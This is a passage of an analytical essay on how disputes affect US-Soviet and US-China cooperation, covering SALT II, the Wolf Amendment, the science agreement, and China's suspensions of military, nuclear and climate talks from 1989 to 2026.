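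| Measurement | What happened to SALT II after January 1980 |
|---|---|
| Meetings | The two sides held no negotiations on long-range weapons until June 1982. |
| Commitments | Both largely kept to the ceilings until 1986, but the Soviet Union never made the cut of about 250 launchers that the treaty required by the end of 1981. |
| Emergency information | The hotline stayed open. Carter had used it in December 1979 to protest to Brezhnev about Afghanistan. |
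| Reducing the risk at home | Both sides went on adding warheads, which the ceilings on launchers did not prevent. |

The Senate's consent mattered less than one might expect because most of the limits required restraint rather than action. Neither government needed a vote or a budget to refrain from building past a ceiling, and each could count the other's launchers by satellite. The main provision requiring the Soviet Union to destroy weapons failed. An unratified agreement would probably do worse where cooperation needs money or inspectors.

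In May 1986 Reagan announced that the SALT limits would no longer guide American decisions, and in November the United States exceeded one of them by putting cruise missiles on another bomber. He accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty with a new missile and by encoding its test data. This dispute was about arms control itself, and Reagan had disliked the treaty from the start. It would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had approved it. By 1986 many lawmakers wanted to keep the limits, and in August the House voted to deny money for weapons that would exceed them, but the final law did not force Reagan to comply.

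### The ban on NASA's work with China

Congress can also join issues through its control of spending. Since 2011, the Wolf Amendment, named after the Republican congressman Frank Wolf, has barred NASA and the White House science office from spending money to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China". Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment* quotes the ban and describes the arguments over it.

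An agency can use an exception to the ban if, after consulting the FBI, it certifies that the work risks no transfer of sensitive technology and involves no contact with officials tied to human rights abuses. A bill that congress.wiki (2025) summarises would make the ban and this exception permanent law. The technology condition concerns the danger of working with China in space. The human rights condition makes the ban a case of linkage, because an official's human rights record does not affect whether two satellites collide.

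At the debate Payload describes, Dean Cheng of the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies rejected comparisons with the joint flight of 1975, arguing that China values transparency less than the Soviet Union did and that its armed forces are intertwined with its space programme. Dan Hart of the Atlantic Council replied that export controls already protect American technology, and that the ban rules out small projects that might lead to wider diplomacy. Cheng's point is a good reason to keep sensitive engineering out of joint work, but a weaker reason to restrict exchanges of orbital data, which reveal little and which both sides need.

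The ban on cooperation between NASA and China's space agency has an exception that can allow work on a shared risk, if officials have time to consult Congress and lawmakers don't object. In 2021, after consulting Congress, NASA exchanged data with China about spacecraft orbiting Mars to lower the risk of a collision. Payload therefore slightly overstates the ban's effect when it reports that talks on cooperation between the two agencies have completely stalled. Agencies normally have to give 30 days' notice, which would be too slow in an emergency.

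The ban was still in place in 2026. Congress repeats it in NASA's funding acts, according to the Washington Examiner's *Stop letting China exploit NASA research* (2026), which calls for stricter enforcement. *Legislative Checklist 119th Congress* (2026) lists NASA's latest full-year funding law, from January 2026, and a stopgap that runs to 11 December. In May, investigators for the House Select Committee on China identified hundreds of NASA-supported publications that may have broken the ban (*Select Committee Releases Report on NASA’s Research Security*, 2026), which suggests that scientists have kept working together more than Congress intended.

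The White House budget office has proposed a rule that would in effect extend the ban to every federal agency and to scientists with federal grants, according to Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), which cites the Washington Post. Congress has delayed this extension, because its stopgap law also blocks the rule until 11 December. In *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), AIBS urges scientists to press for a longer block. The rule would change how the government awards research grants in general, so lawmakers who oppose it are not necessarily defending cooperation with China.

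### The science agreement

The White House science office is also the American agent for a science and technology agreement that Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed in January 1979, the first major agreement between their governments. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024) lists about 30 agency-level protocols and 40 further agreements under it, on subjects including health, the environment and nuclear safety. The 1979 agreement is not a treaty, so the Senate has no vote on it. The two governments usually renewed it every five years.

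Ten members of Congress called for an end to the US-China science and technology agreement before it was due for renewal in August 2023. Ip, in *US lawmakers urge end to decades-old science and tech agreement with Beijing*, reported that they accused China of spying on American military sites with balloon technology similar to some developed under the agreement. An American fighter had shot down a Chinese balloon that February. The lawmakers were claiming that the dispute and the cooperation were substantively connected, so they would have denied that the balloon was an outside dispute.

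The Biden administration extended the agreement twice, for six months each time, while it negotiated new terms. The agreement lapsed on 27 August 2024. Two weeks later the House passed a bill requiring the State Department to give Congress at least 15 days' notice before any renewal (Ripon Advance, *House passes Barr’s bill to increase oversight of science, tech agreements*, 2024). The bill had not become law when the two governments signed a five-year extension on 13 December.

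Criticism in Congress made a simple renewal politically difficult, though no vote there caused the lapse and the administration had its own complaints about how China shared data. The new version covers much less. McKenzie (2024), in *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*, reported that it covers only basic research and excludes the development of critical and emerging technologies. American lists of those technologies include AI. Even so, Han and Razdan, in *Seminal US-China science pact renewed for 5 years*, found that the changes had not satisfied the agreement's Republican opponents.

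The agreement now runs into 2029. In April 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) opened an inquiry into it, complaining that the government has no central system for tracking what agencies agree to do with China under it. In 2016 Congress had repealed a requirement for regular reports on the agreement.

These laws could restrict talks on AI even if Congress never legislates on those talks. The White House science office helps make American AI policy, and the Wolf Amendment restricts its bilateral work with China. In 2011 the office spent about $3,500 on meetings with Chinese officials, and Congress's auditors found that it had broken the law. The Justice Department held that Congress could not stop the president from choosing who conducts diplomacy. The two sides never settled that disagreement, so a lawmaker who objected to the office's part in AI talks would have a legal argument. Congress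 may also impose wider limits. ICAS's *L.E.A.D. Legislative Brief* describes lawmakers writing China restrictions into statute because they expect the president to be flexible.

### The case for letting legislatures link

A president's threat to end cooperation on a shared risk is hard to believe if he could reverse the decision within a week, but a law is harder to reverse. Putnam quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that a negotiator's power often rests on "a manifest inability to make concessions". Brezhnev had reason to take American objections to the Soviet emigration tax seriously in 1973 because Nixon, who wanted the trade agreement, could not lower tariffs without Congress's approval.

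Legislatures also take up the cases of people whom diplomats would rather not discuss in public. Jews in Kiev whom the Soviet government would not let leave appealed directly to the American people. The Wende Museum's *The Education Tax and the Jackson-Vanik Amendment* quotes their complaint that "the laws of this country no longer protect us". Nixon and Kissinger preferred to raise such cases quietly. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb, supported the Jackson-Vanik amendment in an open letter to Congress in 1973. He thought that a state closed to its own citizens and to the outside world was dangerous to its neighbours. If he was right, restrictions on emigration were connected to the danger of war, and a government that treated them separately was ignoring part of the risk.

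A threat changes a rival's behaviour only if the rival also expects a reward for complying. A law that is hard to repeal makes the penalty believable, but it also gives the rival reason to doubt that complying will be rewarded. Congress kept Russia under the Jackson-Vanik amendment until 2012, about two decades after Russians had become free to emigrate, and the law that released Russia also imposed new sanctions over a different human rights case.

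Waivers deal with part of this problem by letting a president lift the penalty when the other side complies, but he can also lift it when the other side does not. China received a yearly waiver from 1980. In 1993 President Bill Clinton made the next renewal depend on progress in human rights. A year later he renewed China's trade terms, though he admitted that progress had fallen short.

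## Suspending talks as a protest: China's military and nuclear talks with the United States

China has repeatedly suspended its military talks with the United States since 1999, most often over US arms sales to Taiwan. A foreign ministry can stop a series of meetings with a one-page announcement, whereas a law like Jackson-Vanik takes years to pass and longer to repeal. Some of the suspended talks are meant to keep ships and aircraft from colliding. It is not obvious why China would stop these, since a collision could kill Chinese crews as easily as American ones.

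### Why a government stops talks that protect it

One reason is that a single suspension adds little risk. Suppose regular talks between two navies lower the chance of a deadly collision from 2% a year to 1%. Stopping them for six months adds about half a percentage point of risk. The halt will almost certainly not cause a collision, and if one does happen, nobody can prove that the missing meetings caused it. Ten such halts add nearly 5 percentage points, but leaders decide on them one at a time.

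For China, suspending talks is better than most other forms of protest. It needs no money or new law, it makes the news the same day, and an invitation to the next meeting is enough to end it. Tariffs invite retaliation. Sanctions on American arms makers do little harm because US law already bars those firms from selling weapons to China. Military exercises are expensive and can cause the accident that the talks were meant to prevent.

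Suspending talks also does the most harm to the side that wants them more, which has usually been the United States. *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan, 2014), a Congressional Research Service report, notes the complaint that American officials gave China leverage by valuing the contacts so highly and repeatedly asking for hotlines, visits and safety meetings.

But if China loses little by suspending the talks, the protest is weak, because it gives Washington little evidence of how much China cares about an arms sale. After a few suspensions, American officials also learn that the talks always resume. The protest can also hurt the wrong people. Kan points out that China's suspensions fell hardest on the US Navy, the service most in favour of dealing with China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

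### What each side thinks the talks are for

Beijing also makes the more principled argument that safety talks depend on political trust. A 1999 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research institute, called the two countries' approaches to military contacts "diametrically opposed". The United States started with low-level contacts and hoped they would lead to agreement on strategy, while China wanted that agreement first and expected practical cooperation to follow. In 2011 Chen Zhou, a researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, said much the same about openness, that Western armed forces expect it to produce trust while the PLA wants trust first. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations* describes the same disagreement in 2026.

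If that is right, an arms sale to Taiwan removes the basis for the talks, so halting them is at least consistent. The Biden administration often called for "guardrails" to keep a crisis from escalating. According to The Diplomat, a Chinese spokesman replied in July 2022 that the guardrails already existed, in the three joint communiqués that the two governments issued between 1972 and 1982. Those documents are best known for what they say about Taiwan.

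Chinese officials also worry that safety rules would make it easier for American ships and reconnaissance planes to operate near China's coast. If the United States flew 100 patrols a year, each with a one in 1,000 chance of a collision, there would be one collision every ten years on average. If new rules halved the risk of each flight and the United States responded by flying twice as often, the collision rate would stay the same, but China would have 200 patrols a year off its coast. Kurt Campbell, a former American official for Asia, wrote in 2014 that China deters by keeping others uncertain, so it sees some value in the two forces not knowing each other's habits.

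The objection assumes that the United States would fly more, which is doubtful. American patrols continued during the suspensions, and their number probably depends more on what American commanders want to find out than on the risk of a collision. China may therefore be overestimating how much suspending talks discourages them. But the objection doesn't depend entirely on the number of flights, because China wants the patrols to end and so has little reason to sign rules for conducting them safely. At a maritime safety meeting in October 2010, PLA officers rejected the idea that a collision could be an accident and said that any collision would be America's fault for operating there.

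The United States responds that talks matter most when relations are bad, because each side is then most likely to mistake a pilot's error for an attack. Michael Schiffer, a Pentagon official, said in 2011 that military contacts should be neither a reward nor a punishment. DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024) describes the Biden administration's policy on nuclear arms control as "compartmentalization", which means insulating the talks from other disputes.

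The United States has also suspended or limited talks because of disputes. It cut off military contacts with China in 1989 and restricted them in 2001. In July 2024, the State Department accused China of following "Russia's lead" by refusing arms control talks because of other disputes. But the United States had itself broken off a dialogue with Russia on nuclear stability after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

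### The suspensions since 1989

Most of the entries up to 2011 come from Kan. The durations are approximate because the two sides often resumed minor contacts well before major ones.

| Start | Trigger | What stopped, and who stopped it | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1989 | China's killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square | The United States stopped military contacts and arms sales | Over 4 years for contacts; the arms ban remains | President Clinton decided to re-engage in autumn 1993 |
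| May 1999 | US aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade | China stopped high-level military contacts, arms control talks and human rights talks | 8 months for defence talks | The United States agreed to pay compensation; defence talks resumed in January 2000 |
| April 2001 | A Chinese fighter and a US reconnaissance plane collided | The US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, limited contacts to those approved case by case | About a year and a half | President Jiang Zemin visited President George W. Bush in October 2002; defence talks followed |
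| Autumn 2007 | Arms sales to Taiwan | China refused a maritime safety meeting and port calls in Hong Kong | 2 to 3 months | Defence talks went ahead in December |
| October 2008 | Arms sales to Taiwan | China stopped some military exchanges and talks on the spread of weapons | 5 months | Policy talks resumed after President Obama took office |
| January 2010 | Arms sales to Taiwan | China put off some military exchanges and security talks | 8 to 12 months | Preparations for President Hu Jintao's visit to Washington in January 2011 |
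| September 2011 | Arms sales to Taiwan | China put off an admiral's visit, a band tour and two joint exercises | Under 3 months | Defence talks went ahead in December |
| August 2022 | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | China halted eight kinds of talks and cooperation | 3 months to 2 years | Leaders' meetings in November 2022 and November 2023 |
| February 2023 | A Chinese balloon crossed the United States | The United States put off its secretary of state's trip to Beijing; China refused a call between defence ministers | 4 months for the trip | The secretary of state, Antony Blinken, went in June |
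| July 2024 | Arms sales to Taiwan, according to China | China halted nuclear arms control talks | No new formal round by December 2026 | |

Many of the halts were smaller than they sounded. The Diplomat writes that China cut all military contacts in 2010, but the aircraft carrier Nimitz visited Hong Kong that February. A Pentagon official went to Beijing in April to discuss missing servicemen, and the US commander for the Pacific visited in May. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff said in February that he didn't know of any military activity that had been stopped after it was under way. The clearest snub came in June, when China declined to receive Robert Gates, the US defence secretary. The arms sales may not have been the only reason, because South Korea had just concluded that North Korea, China's ally, had sunk a South Korean warship, which would have made a visit awkward.

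In 1999 the United States paid compensation for bombing China's embassy in Belgrade. But after China stopped talks over arms sales to Taiwan in 2007, 2008, 2010 and 2011, it resumed them without getting Washington to withdraw the sales. Several of the longer breaks ended around a meeting of leaders, who like to have something to announce. The timing of safety talks then depends on the leaders' schedules, which may have little to do with when the danger is greatest.

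### The eight measures of August 2022

Pelosi left Taiwan on 3 August 2022, and China began large exercises around the island the next day. On 5 August China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced its eight measures. *China cuts off vital U.S. contacts over Pelosi Taiwan visit* (Knickmeyer, Rising and Miller, 2022) reported that by then more than 100 Chinese warplanes and ten warships had taken part in the exercises, and missiles had flown over Taiwan. So China called off talks on military safety in a week when an accident was unusually likely.

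| Measure | China's word | First clear sign of a return |
|---|---|---|
| Talks between regional military commanders | Cancelled | A video call in September 2024 |
| Defence policy talks | Cancelled | A meeting in Washington in January 2024 |
| Maritime safety meetings | Cancelled | A meeting in Hawaii in April 2024 |
| Return of illegal migrants | Suspended | A charter flight to China in mid-2024 |
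| Legal help in criminal cases | Suspended | Security ministers discussed law enforcement in February 2024 |
| Work against cross-border crime | Suspended | The same meeting |
| Work against illegal drugs | Suspended | The leaders' agreement of November 2023 |
| Climate talks | Suspended | The leaders' meeting of November 2022 |

The Diplomat called cancelling the military talks a dangerous step, but all three sets of talks eventually resumed. Cancelling the maritime meetings did not end the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which had set them up. As Kan explains, that agreement only arranged for the two sides to meet and discuss safety, and set no rules for how ships should behave or how officers should communicate in a crisis.

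China did not suspend trade and economic talks. According to Knickmeyer and colleagues, it hoped Biden would lift the tariffs Trump had placed on Chinese goods. China therefore stopped talks that Washington wanted and kept the ones it wanted itself, as a government would if it chose its protests for leverage. The White House called the halt "irresponsible" but said some channels between the two militaries were still open. The two defence ministers met in Cambodia that November.

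An American fighter shot down the Chinese balloon on 4 February 2023, and China refused a call from the US defence secretary the same day. It later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for one. In June China turned down a meeting between the defence ministers in Singapore. Its minister, Li Shangfu, had been under American sanctions since 2018 over Russian weapons, and Beijing wanted Washington to lift them first. The United States kept the sanctions, but China dismissed Li in October for unrelated reasons. On 15 November 2023 Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed to resume military talks.

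Several near misses occurred while the talks were suspended. The US military said that a Chinese fighter flew within about 20 feet of an American reconnaissance plane in December 2022. In June 2023 a Chinese warship cut across the path of an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait. These incidents are hard to blame on the missing meetings. Chinese fighters had also made unusually close intercepts in 2010, when the two sides did hold a maritime safety meeting. American officials said that dangerous intercepts fell sharply after the November 2023 summit, though the maritime talks did not resume until April 2024.

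The timing supports Beijing's view that top leaders' decisions matter more than safety meetings, but it weakens the rest of Beijing's argument. If Xi could make the intercepts safer within weeks, without any change in American arms sales or patrols, he could have done so a year earlier, and pilots on both sides would have been safer whether or not the two governments trusted each other.

### Drugs, sanctions and tariffs

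Of the areas of cooperation that China halted in August 2022, it had the most to withhold on illegal drugs. Synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, killed more than 70,000 people in the United States that year. Most of the fentanyl came from Mexican gangs that made it with chemicals from China. China had few fentanyl deaths of its own, so the risk was barely shared, and halting cooperation did China almost no harm at home.

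China also wanted an old grievance resolved. In 2020 the US Commerce Department had put the Chinese police's forensic science institute on a trade blacklist over the repression of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. Chinese officials complained that Washington was asking for help with drugs while punishing the institute that helped to identify them. The United States took the institute off the list when Biden and Xi agreed to restart the cooperation in November 2023.

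This is the clearest concession China got for any of the eight measures, and it was unrelated to Taiwan, the stated reason for the halt. Once China had stopped the cooperation over Pelosi's visit, it could ask for something else in return for resuming it. The blacklisting was a human rights measure, so the United States gave up a penalty on one issue to get help on another, in effect a package deal. A joint working group on drugs met in Beijing in January 2024, and that September China imposed controls on three more fentanyl ingredients.

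In 2025 the United States, rather than China, linked trade to drug cooperation. Trump put a 10% tariff on Chinese goods in February and raised it to 20% in March, saying China was not doing enough to stop the flow of fentanyl chemicals. China called fentanyl America's own problem and answered with tariffs on American farm goods. But it did not declare another halt to drug cooperation, and that summer it tightened its controls on nitazenes, another group of powerful synthetic opioids. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, Trump agreed to cut the fentanyl tariff back to 10%. In November China restricted exports of 13 chemicals to North America.

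China probably held back from declaring a second suspension of the drug talks because doing so would have confirmed Trump's stated reason for the tariff, that China wouldn't cooperate on drugs. The 2022 suspension didn't have this drawback because China was protesting about something unrelated to drugs.

It is less clear whether the tariff helped. China had already tightened its controls in 2024, when there was no fentanyl tariff, so it might have taken some of its 2025 steps anyway. The tariff cut in November clearly rewarded China for restricting the 13 chemicals, but it also gave Chinese officials a reason to save future steps against drugs for the next trade negotiation.

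### One meeting on nuclear weapons

On 6 November 2023 Mallory Stewart, the American assistant secretary of state for arms control, met her Chinese counterpart, Sun Xiaobo, in Washington. Kuramitsu (2023), in *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*, called it the first such meeting in nearly five years. The United States wanted China to be more open about its nuclear forces and to discuss practical ways to reduce risk, including in outer space. China was expanding its arsenal quickly, and the Pentagon expected it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, compared with roughly 3,800 for the United States. The Chinese side stressed mutual respect and a broad idea of "common" security.

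Both governments called the talks candid and constructive, but the talks produced no specific result and no date for another round. A senior American official told Reuters the next day, "I wouldn't say we learned anything new". Biden and Xi nevertheless agreed at their summit nine days after the talks that consultations on arms control should continue.

By the summer of 2024 American officials were saying publicly that China had declined a second round of arms control talks and had given no real answer to their suggestions. On 17 July a Chinese state news service asked the foreign ministry about this. The spokesman, Lin Jian, replied that repeated arms sales to Taiwan, along with other acts he didn't name, had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere", so China had decided to hold off on another round. He added that China was still willing to communicate about arms control if the United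 States respected its core interests. His full answer is in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2024).

### Were the arms sales the real reason?

A week later, Gregory Kulacki, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why* (Kulacki, 2024) that arms sales to Taiwan were only part of the reason. He noted that Lin had blamed the political atmosphere in general, and he listed other things that had damaged it, including tariffs, limits on technology, more American military activity near China, and two administrations' description of China as a strategic competitor. He also thought both sides had left the November meeting disappointed.

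Kulacki's most interesting evidence concerns unofficial talks in Shanghai in March 2024. Reuters' *US and China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years* (2024) reported that the Chinese participants assured the Americans that China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan. Hu Side, a former head of China's nuclear weapons laboratory, led the Chinese group. One Chinese veteran of these meetings told Kulacki's organisation afterwards that he had "lost heart" and that it was too late to avoid an arms race. Kulacki writes that someone summarised the experts' opinions for senior officials, and he thinks it "highly likely" that this influenced the decision. He is guessing about that influence, and the experts may have been gloomy because they already knew what their government thought.

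The dates of the arms sales offer another test of his argument. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists the packages that Washington approved between the November meeting and the halt: $300 million in December, $75 million in February, and $300 million and $360 million in June. In April Congress also provided $2 billion to help Taiwan pay for weapons. The sales were therefore recent, but the four packages total just over $1 billion, much less than the roughly $6 billion of January 2010.

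China had also already responded to these arms sales. On 12 July, five days before the halt became public, it announced measures against six American military companies and five executives, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 15, 2024* (2024). Other talks continued. In the eight months after the nuclear meeting, while Washington was approving the sales, the two sides restarted their defence policy talks and maritime safety meetings and opened talks on AI. Their regional commanders spoke in September, after the halt. By contrast, China had responded to earlier arms sales by stopping these kinds of military contacts.

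If arms sales had been China's only reason for suspending the nuclear talks, it would probably have disrupted the military talks first. Kulacki is therefore right that there were other reasons, but his own explanation has the same problem. Tariffs and American military pressure made conditions worse for maritime safety talks as much as for nuclear ones, and China kept the maritime talks going.

A better explanation is that China didn't much want to discuss its nuclear forces. The openness the United States requested was a bigger concession for China, because a country with a smaller arsenal depends more on the other side not knowing exactly what it has or where. China's reluctance was also long-standing. In 2006 Bush and Hu discussed having the commander of China's nuclear missile force visit his American counterpart. The commander never set a date, and in June 2007 a Pentagon official told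 Congress that the PLA would not schedule a dialogue on nuclear policy either. Kan explains that the PLA regarded uncertainty as part of its deterrent.

The arms sales gave China a respectable public reason for a refusal it had probably already decided on. They may still have had a small effect, since it is easier to skip an unwelcome meeting when the other side has just given offence. The July 2024 suspension is therefore weak evidence that outside disputes end cooperation on nuclear risk, because the two sides were cooperating little beforehand and disagreed about what the talks should cover.

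### Nuclear contacts in 2026

The formal talks had not resumed by December 2026, and the Arms Control Association still gives November 2023 as the date of the last US-China meeting on nuclear arms control. The two governments did discuss nuclear weapons less formally. An American delegation was due to meet Chinese officials during a disarmament conference in Geneva in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Delegation to Meet Chinese Counterparts in Geneva* (2026). After the Beijing summit in May, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed "denuclearization" and that the response had been very positive. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* notes that the Chinese foreign minister's account did not mention nuclear arms control.

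In September American officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had been holding quiet talks with China about the growth of its arsenal and an American allegation that it had carried out a small nuclear test in June 2020. CNN then reported that China had proposed that each side visit the other's weapons laboratories. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that senior Chinese officials denied this on 9 October. Officials from both countries had met in New York that week with British, French and Russian officials. But on 8 October an American official repeated the testing allegation in a public presentation that several diplomats called confrontational.

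On 19 November the United States, China and Russia announced that they would hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but did not say what steps it might lead to. Unofficial talks also continued. That month, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI-Led Delegation Advances U.S.-China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue in Beijing* reported that former American officials had travelled to Beijing to discuss how to prevent accidental or unauthorised nuclear use.

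These contacts don't correspond closely to arms sales. In December 2025, Washington approved about $11 billion in weapons for Taiwan, roughly ten times the value of the packages China complained about in 2024, but the Geneva meeting was scheduled two months later.

### Did the suspensions change American policy?

There is little sign that the August 2022 measures changed how the United States dealt with Taiwan. A senator led another group of lawmakers to Taiwan within two weeks of Pelosi's visit, and in September the Biden administration approved a further $1.1 billion in arms. The next Speaker, Kevin McCarthy, met Taiwan's president in California in April 2023 instead of in Taipei. That may have been a small success for Beijing, but Taiwan's government also preferred California, and China's missiles were surely a bigger worry than the cancelled meetings. In October 2024, three months after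 China halted the nuclear talks, Washington approved nearly $2 billion in air defence missiles and radars for Taiwan.

However, counting what happened after each suspension could miss the effect of expecting one. A president may delay an arms sale to Taiwan to keep China from stopping talks, just as some governments avoided the Dalai Lama. The German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan* counts four major interruptions in arms sales since 2005 and says the earlier ones often came from American worries about losing China's cooperation. One ran from 2011 to 2015, just after China's protests of 2010 and 2011. Nobody can say how much of that gap was due to fear of losing the military talks, since the United States also wanted China's help on trade, North Korea and the climate.

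The fourth interruption is the most favourable to Beijing. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, citing the Financial Times, reports that China privately warned Washington in February 2026 that a large arms sale could derail Trump's planned visit. The visit went ahead in May. Afterwards the United States paused a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan, according to ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026), and it was still on hold in November. The administration says it needs the munitions for the war with Iran, but Trump has called the sales "a very good negotiating chip" and said he discussed them with Xi in detail.

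If the warning did work, it was because China threatened a summit that Trump wanted for himself, with trade on the agenda. No threat to maritime or nuclear talks had stopped an arms sale of that size. American officials had for years called such talks vital, but presidents kept selling arms at the risk of losing the talks, so China could see roughly how much Washington valued them.

The delay in US arms sales to Taiwan may also make China more likely to suspend talks again. According to the German Marshall Fund, China takes the delay as proof that it has a say in when the United States sells arms to Taiwan, and the longer the delay lasts, the angrier China will be when Washington lifts it. China could then see a sale as a broken promise, where it might once have made only a routine protest.

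## What the break in US-China climate talks stopped and what it did not

The climate talks that China suspended in August 2022 are a better test of how a dispute over Taiwan can affect cooperation than the nuclear talks it halted in 2024. China was reluctant to discuss its nuclear forces anyway, so the 2024 halt is poor evidence. Taiwan has nothing to do with emissions, and in 2022 the two governments were about to start joint climate work that both had helped to plan. They had also spent a year and a half arguing in public about whether climate could be kept separate from their other disputes.

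### Kerry's standalone issue and Wang's oasis

A week after President Biden's inauguration, a reporter asked his climate envoy, John Kerry, how he would get China to negotiate. Kerry mentioned the theft of intellectual property, access to markets and the South China Sea, and promised that such issues "will never be traded for anything that has to do with climate", which he called a "critical standalone issue" (White House, 2021). He said the two countries had to find a way to "compartmentalize" because China produced about 30% of the world's emissions and the United States about 15%.

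Kerry was reassuring Americans who feared he would go soft on China while proposing to China that the two countries keep the climate talks separate from their other disputes. The reassurance made the proposal less attractive to China. From Beijing's perspective, Washington wanted help on an issue it cared about but had ruled out making concessions in return.

China rejected the idea the next day. Zhao Lijian, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that cooperation in specific areas was "unlike flowers that can bloom in a greenhouse despite winter chill", as quoted in The China Project's *Beijing rejects idea of climate as ‘standalone issue’ in U.S.-China relations* (2021). The foreign minister, Wang Yi, gave the better-known version of this argument when he spoke to Kerry by video on 1 September 2021. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy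 for Climate John Kerry* (2021), Wang said that the United States wanted climate cooperation to be an "oasis", but that an oasis surrounded by deserts would sooner or later become desert too. He told Washington to respond to "two lists" of Chinese complaints, which included American sanctions and visa restrictions.

Wang may simply have been predicting that governments that distrust each other will eventually stop cooperating on anything. But he could also make the prediction come true, and he had sounded more threatening in April, when he said that the United States could not count on Chinese help with "issues it cares about" if it kept confronting China over matters such as Hong Kong and Taiwan. In that remark, he treated climate as an American concern, which China could use as leverage.

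The Americans could not separate the issues completely either. In July 2021, Kerry's adviser Jonathan Pershing told lawmakers that the talks had so far avoided subjects such as reports of Uyghur forced labour in Chinese solar panel production. He called climate and human rights abuses "things we distinguish, and we can separate out" (CNN, 2021). Congress then banned imports from Xinjiang unless the importer could show that they were made without forced labour. Xinjiang produced a large share of the world's polysilicon, the main material in solar panels, so this human rights law affected how fast Americans could build solar farms.

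### From Glasgow to Sunnylands

In November 2021, Kerry and his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, surprised the annual UN climate summit in Glasgow with the *U.S.-China Joint Glasgow Declaration on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s* (2021). The two governments planned to set up a working group that would meet regularly and to work together on measuring methane, a powerful greenhouse gas that leaks from coal mines, gas wells, farms and landfills. China was to write a national methane plan before the next summit. Most of these plans begin with "intend to", so neither government could easily be accused of breaking its word. The Associated Press' *China halts climate and military dialogue with US over Pelosi's Taiwan visit* (2022) reported that Kerry had not persuaded China to move away from coal much faster.

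In its *ASPI Note*, the Asia Society expected the working group to start quickly, but nine months later it still had not held an official meeting. The first was probably due in September 2022, according to Climate Home News' *US-China climate working group cancelled after Pelosi’s Taiwan visit*. The US was thought to want methane, clean electricity and forests prioritised on the agenda, and China had reportedly pushed for action by cities. China's reported push is good evidence that it wanted something from the meeting and was not looking for an excuse to avoid it.

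China suspended the talks on 5 August, along with seven other kinds of contact. Kerry said this "punishes the world, particularly the developing world". Caixin's *China’s Climate Envoy Blames U.S. for Beijing’s Decision to Halt Climate Talks* (2022) reports Xie's answer that the United States was "fully responsible". A climate expert quoted in *China suspends climate talks with US* (Hou, 2022) repeated the usual Chinese argument about political trust, but said China would keep pursuing its domestic targets and stay in the UN negotiations.

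Accounts differ on how much contact survived. Xie said in November that unofficial exchanges had never stopped (S&P Global, 2022). But Bearak and Friedman (2022), in *After Months of Silence, Chinese and U.S. Climate Envoys Briefly Speak*, treated his meeting with Kerry at that month's UN summit in Egypt as the only breakthrough since August. Both accounts could be right if staff or outside experts stayed in touch while the envoys said little to each other. Kerry said the conversations in Egypt had no agendas, notes or decisions, according to Climate Home News' *Biden and Xi unshackle Cop27 climate teams to formalise talks*.

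Biden and Xi met in Bali on 14 November, and two days later Kerry confirmed that formal talks had resumed (CNN's *Kerry*, 2022). Byford Tsang, an analyst at the think tank E3G, pointed out that China had not officially announced the end of the suspension. Neither side had changed its position on emissions, so a disagreement about climate had not caused the break.

The working group took much longer to revive. The Chinese balloon soured relations again in February 2023, and Kerry did not get to Beijing until July, when he and Xie spoke for about four hours on the first day (Hong Kong Free Press (2023)). That same week Xi told a conference that China alone would decide how fast it cut emissions. The envoys met again in early November at Sunnylands, an estate in California. They published the result on 14 November, the day before Biden and Xi met near San Francisco. In the *Sunnylands Statement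 on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* by Kerry and Xie (2023), the two countries agreed to:

- start the working group, led by the two envoys, on energy, methane, recycling, forests and the work of cities and provinces;
- support tripling the world's renewable capacity by 2030, and build enough at home to replace some coal, oil and gas power;
- aim for at least five large carbon capture projects each by 2030;
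- set national targets for 2035 that cover the whole economy and every greenhouse gas;
- work for an agreed list of points in the decision of the next UN summit, in Dubai.

The 2035 targets were probably China's biggest concession, because its main targets until then had covered only carbon dioxide.

The working group finally met by video in January 2024 (Argus' *China, US launch climate action working group*). John Podesta and Liu Zhenmin then replaced Kerry and Xie and led a meeting in Washington in May. The group met again in Beijing from 4 to 6 September and by then had four subgroups, according to the official summary on Publicnow (2024). This meeting went ahead seven weeks after China announced that it had halted nuclear talks over arms sales to Taiwan, so China could evidently separate climate cooperation from the rest of the relationship and chose which talks to stop.

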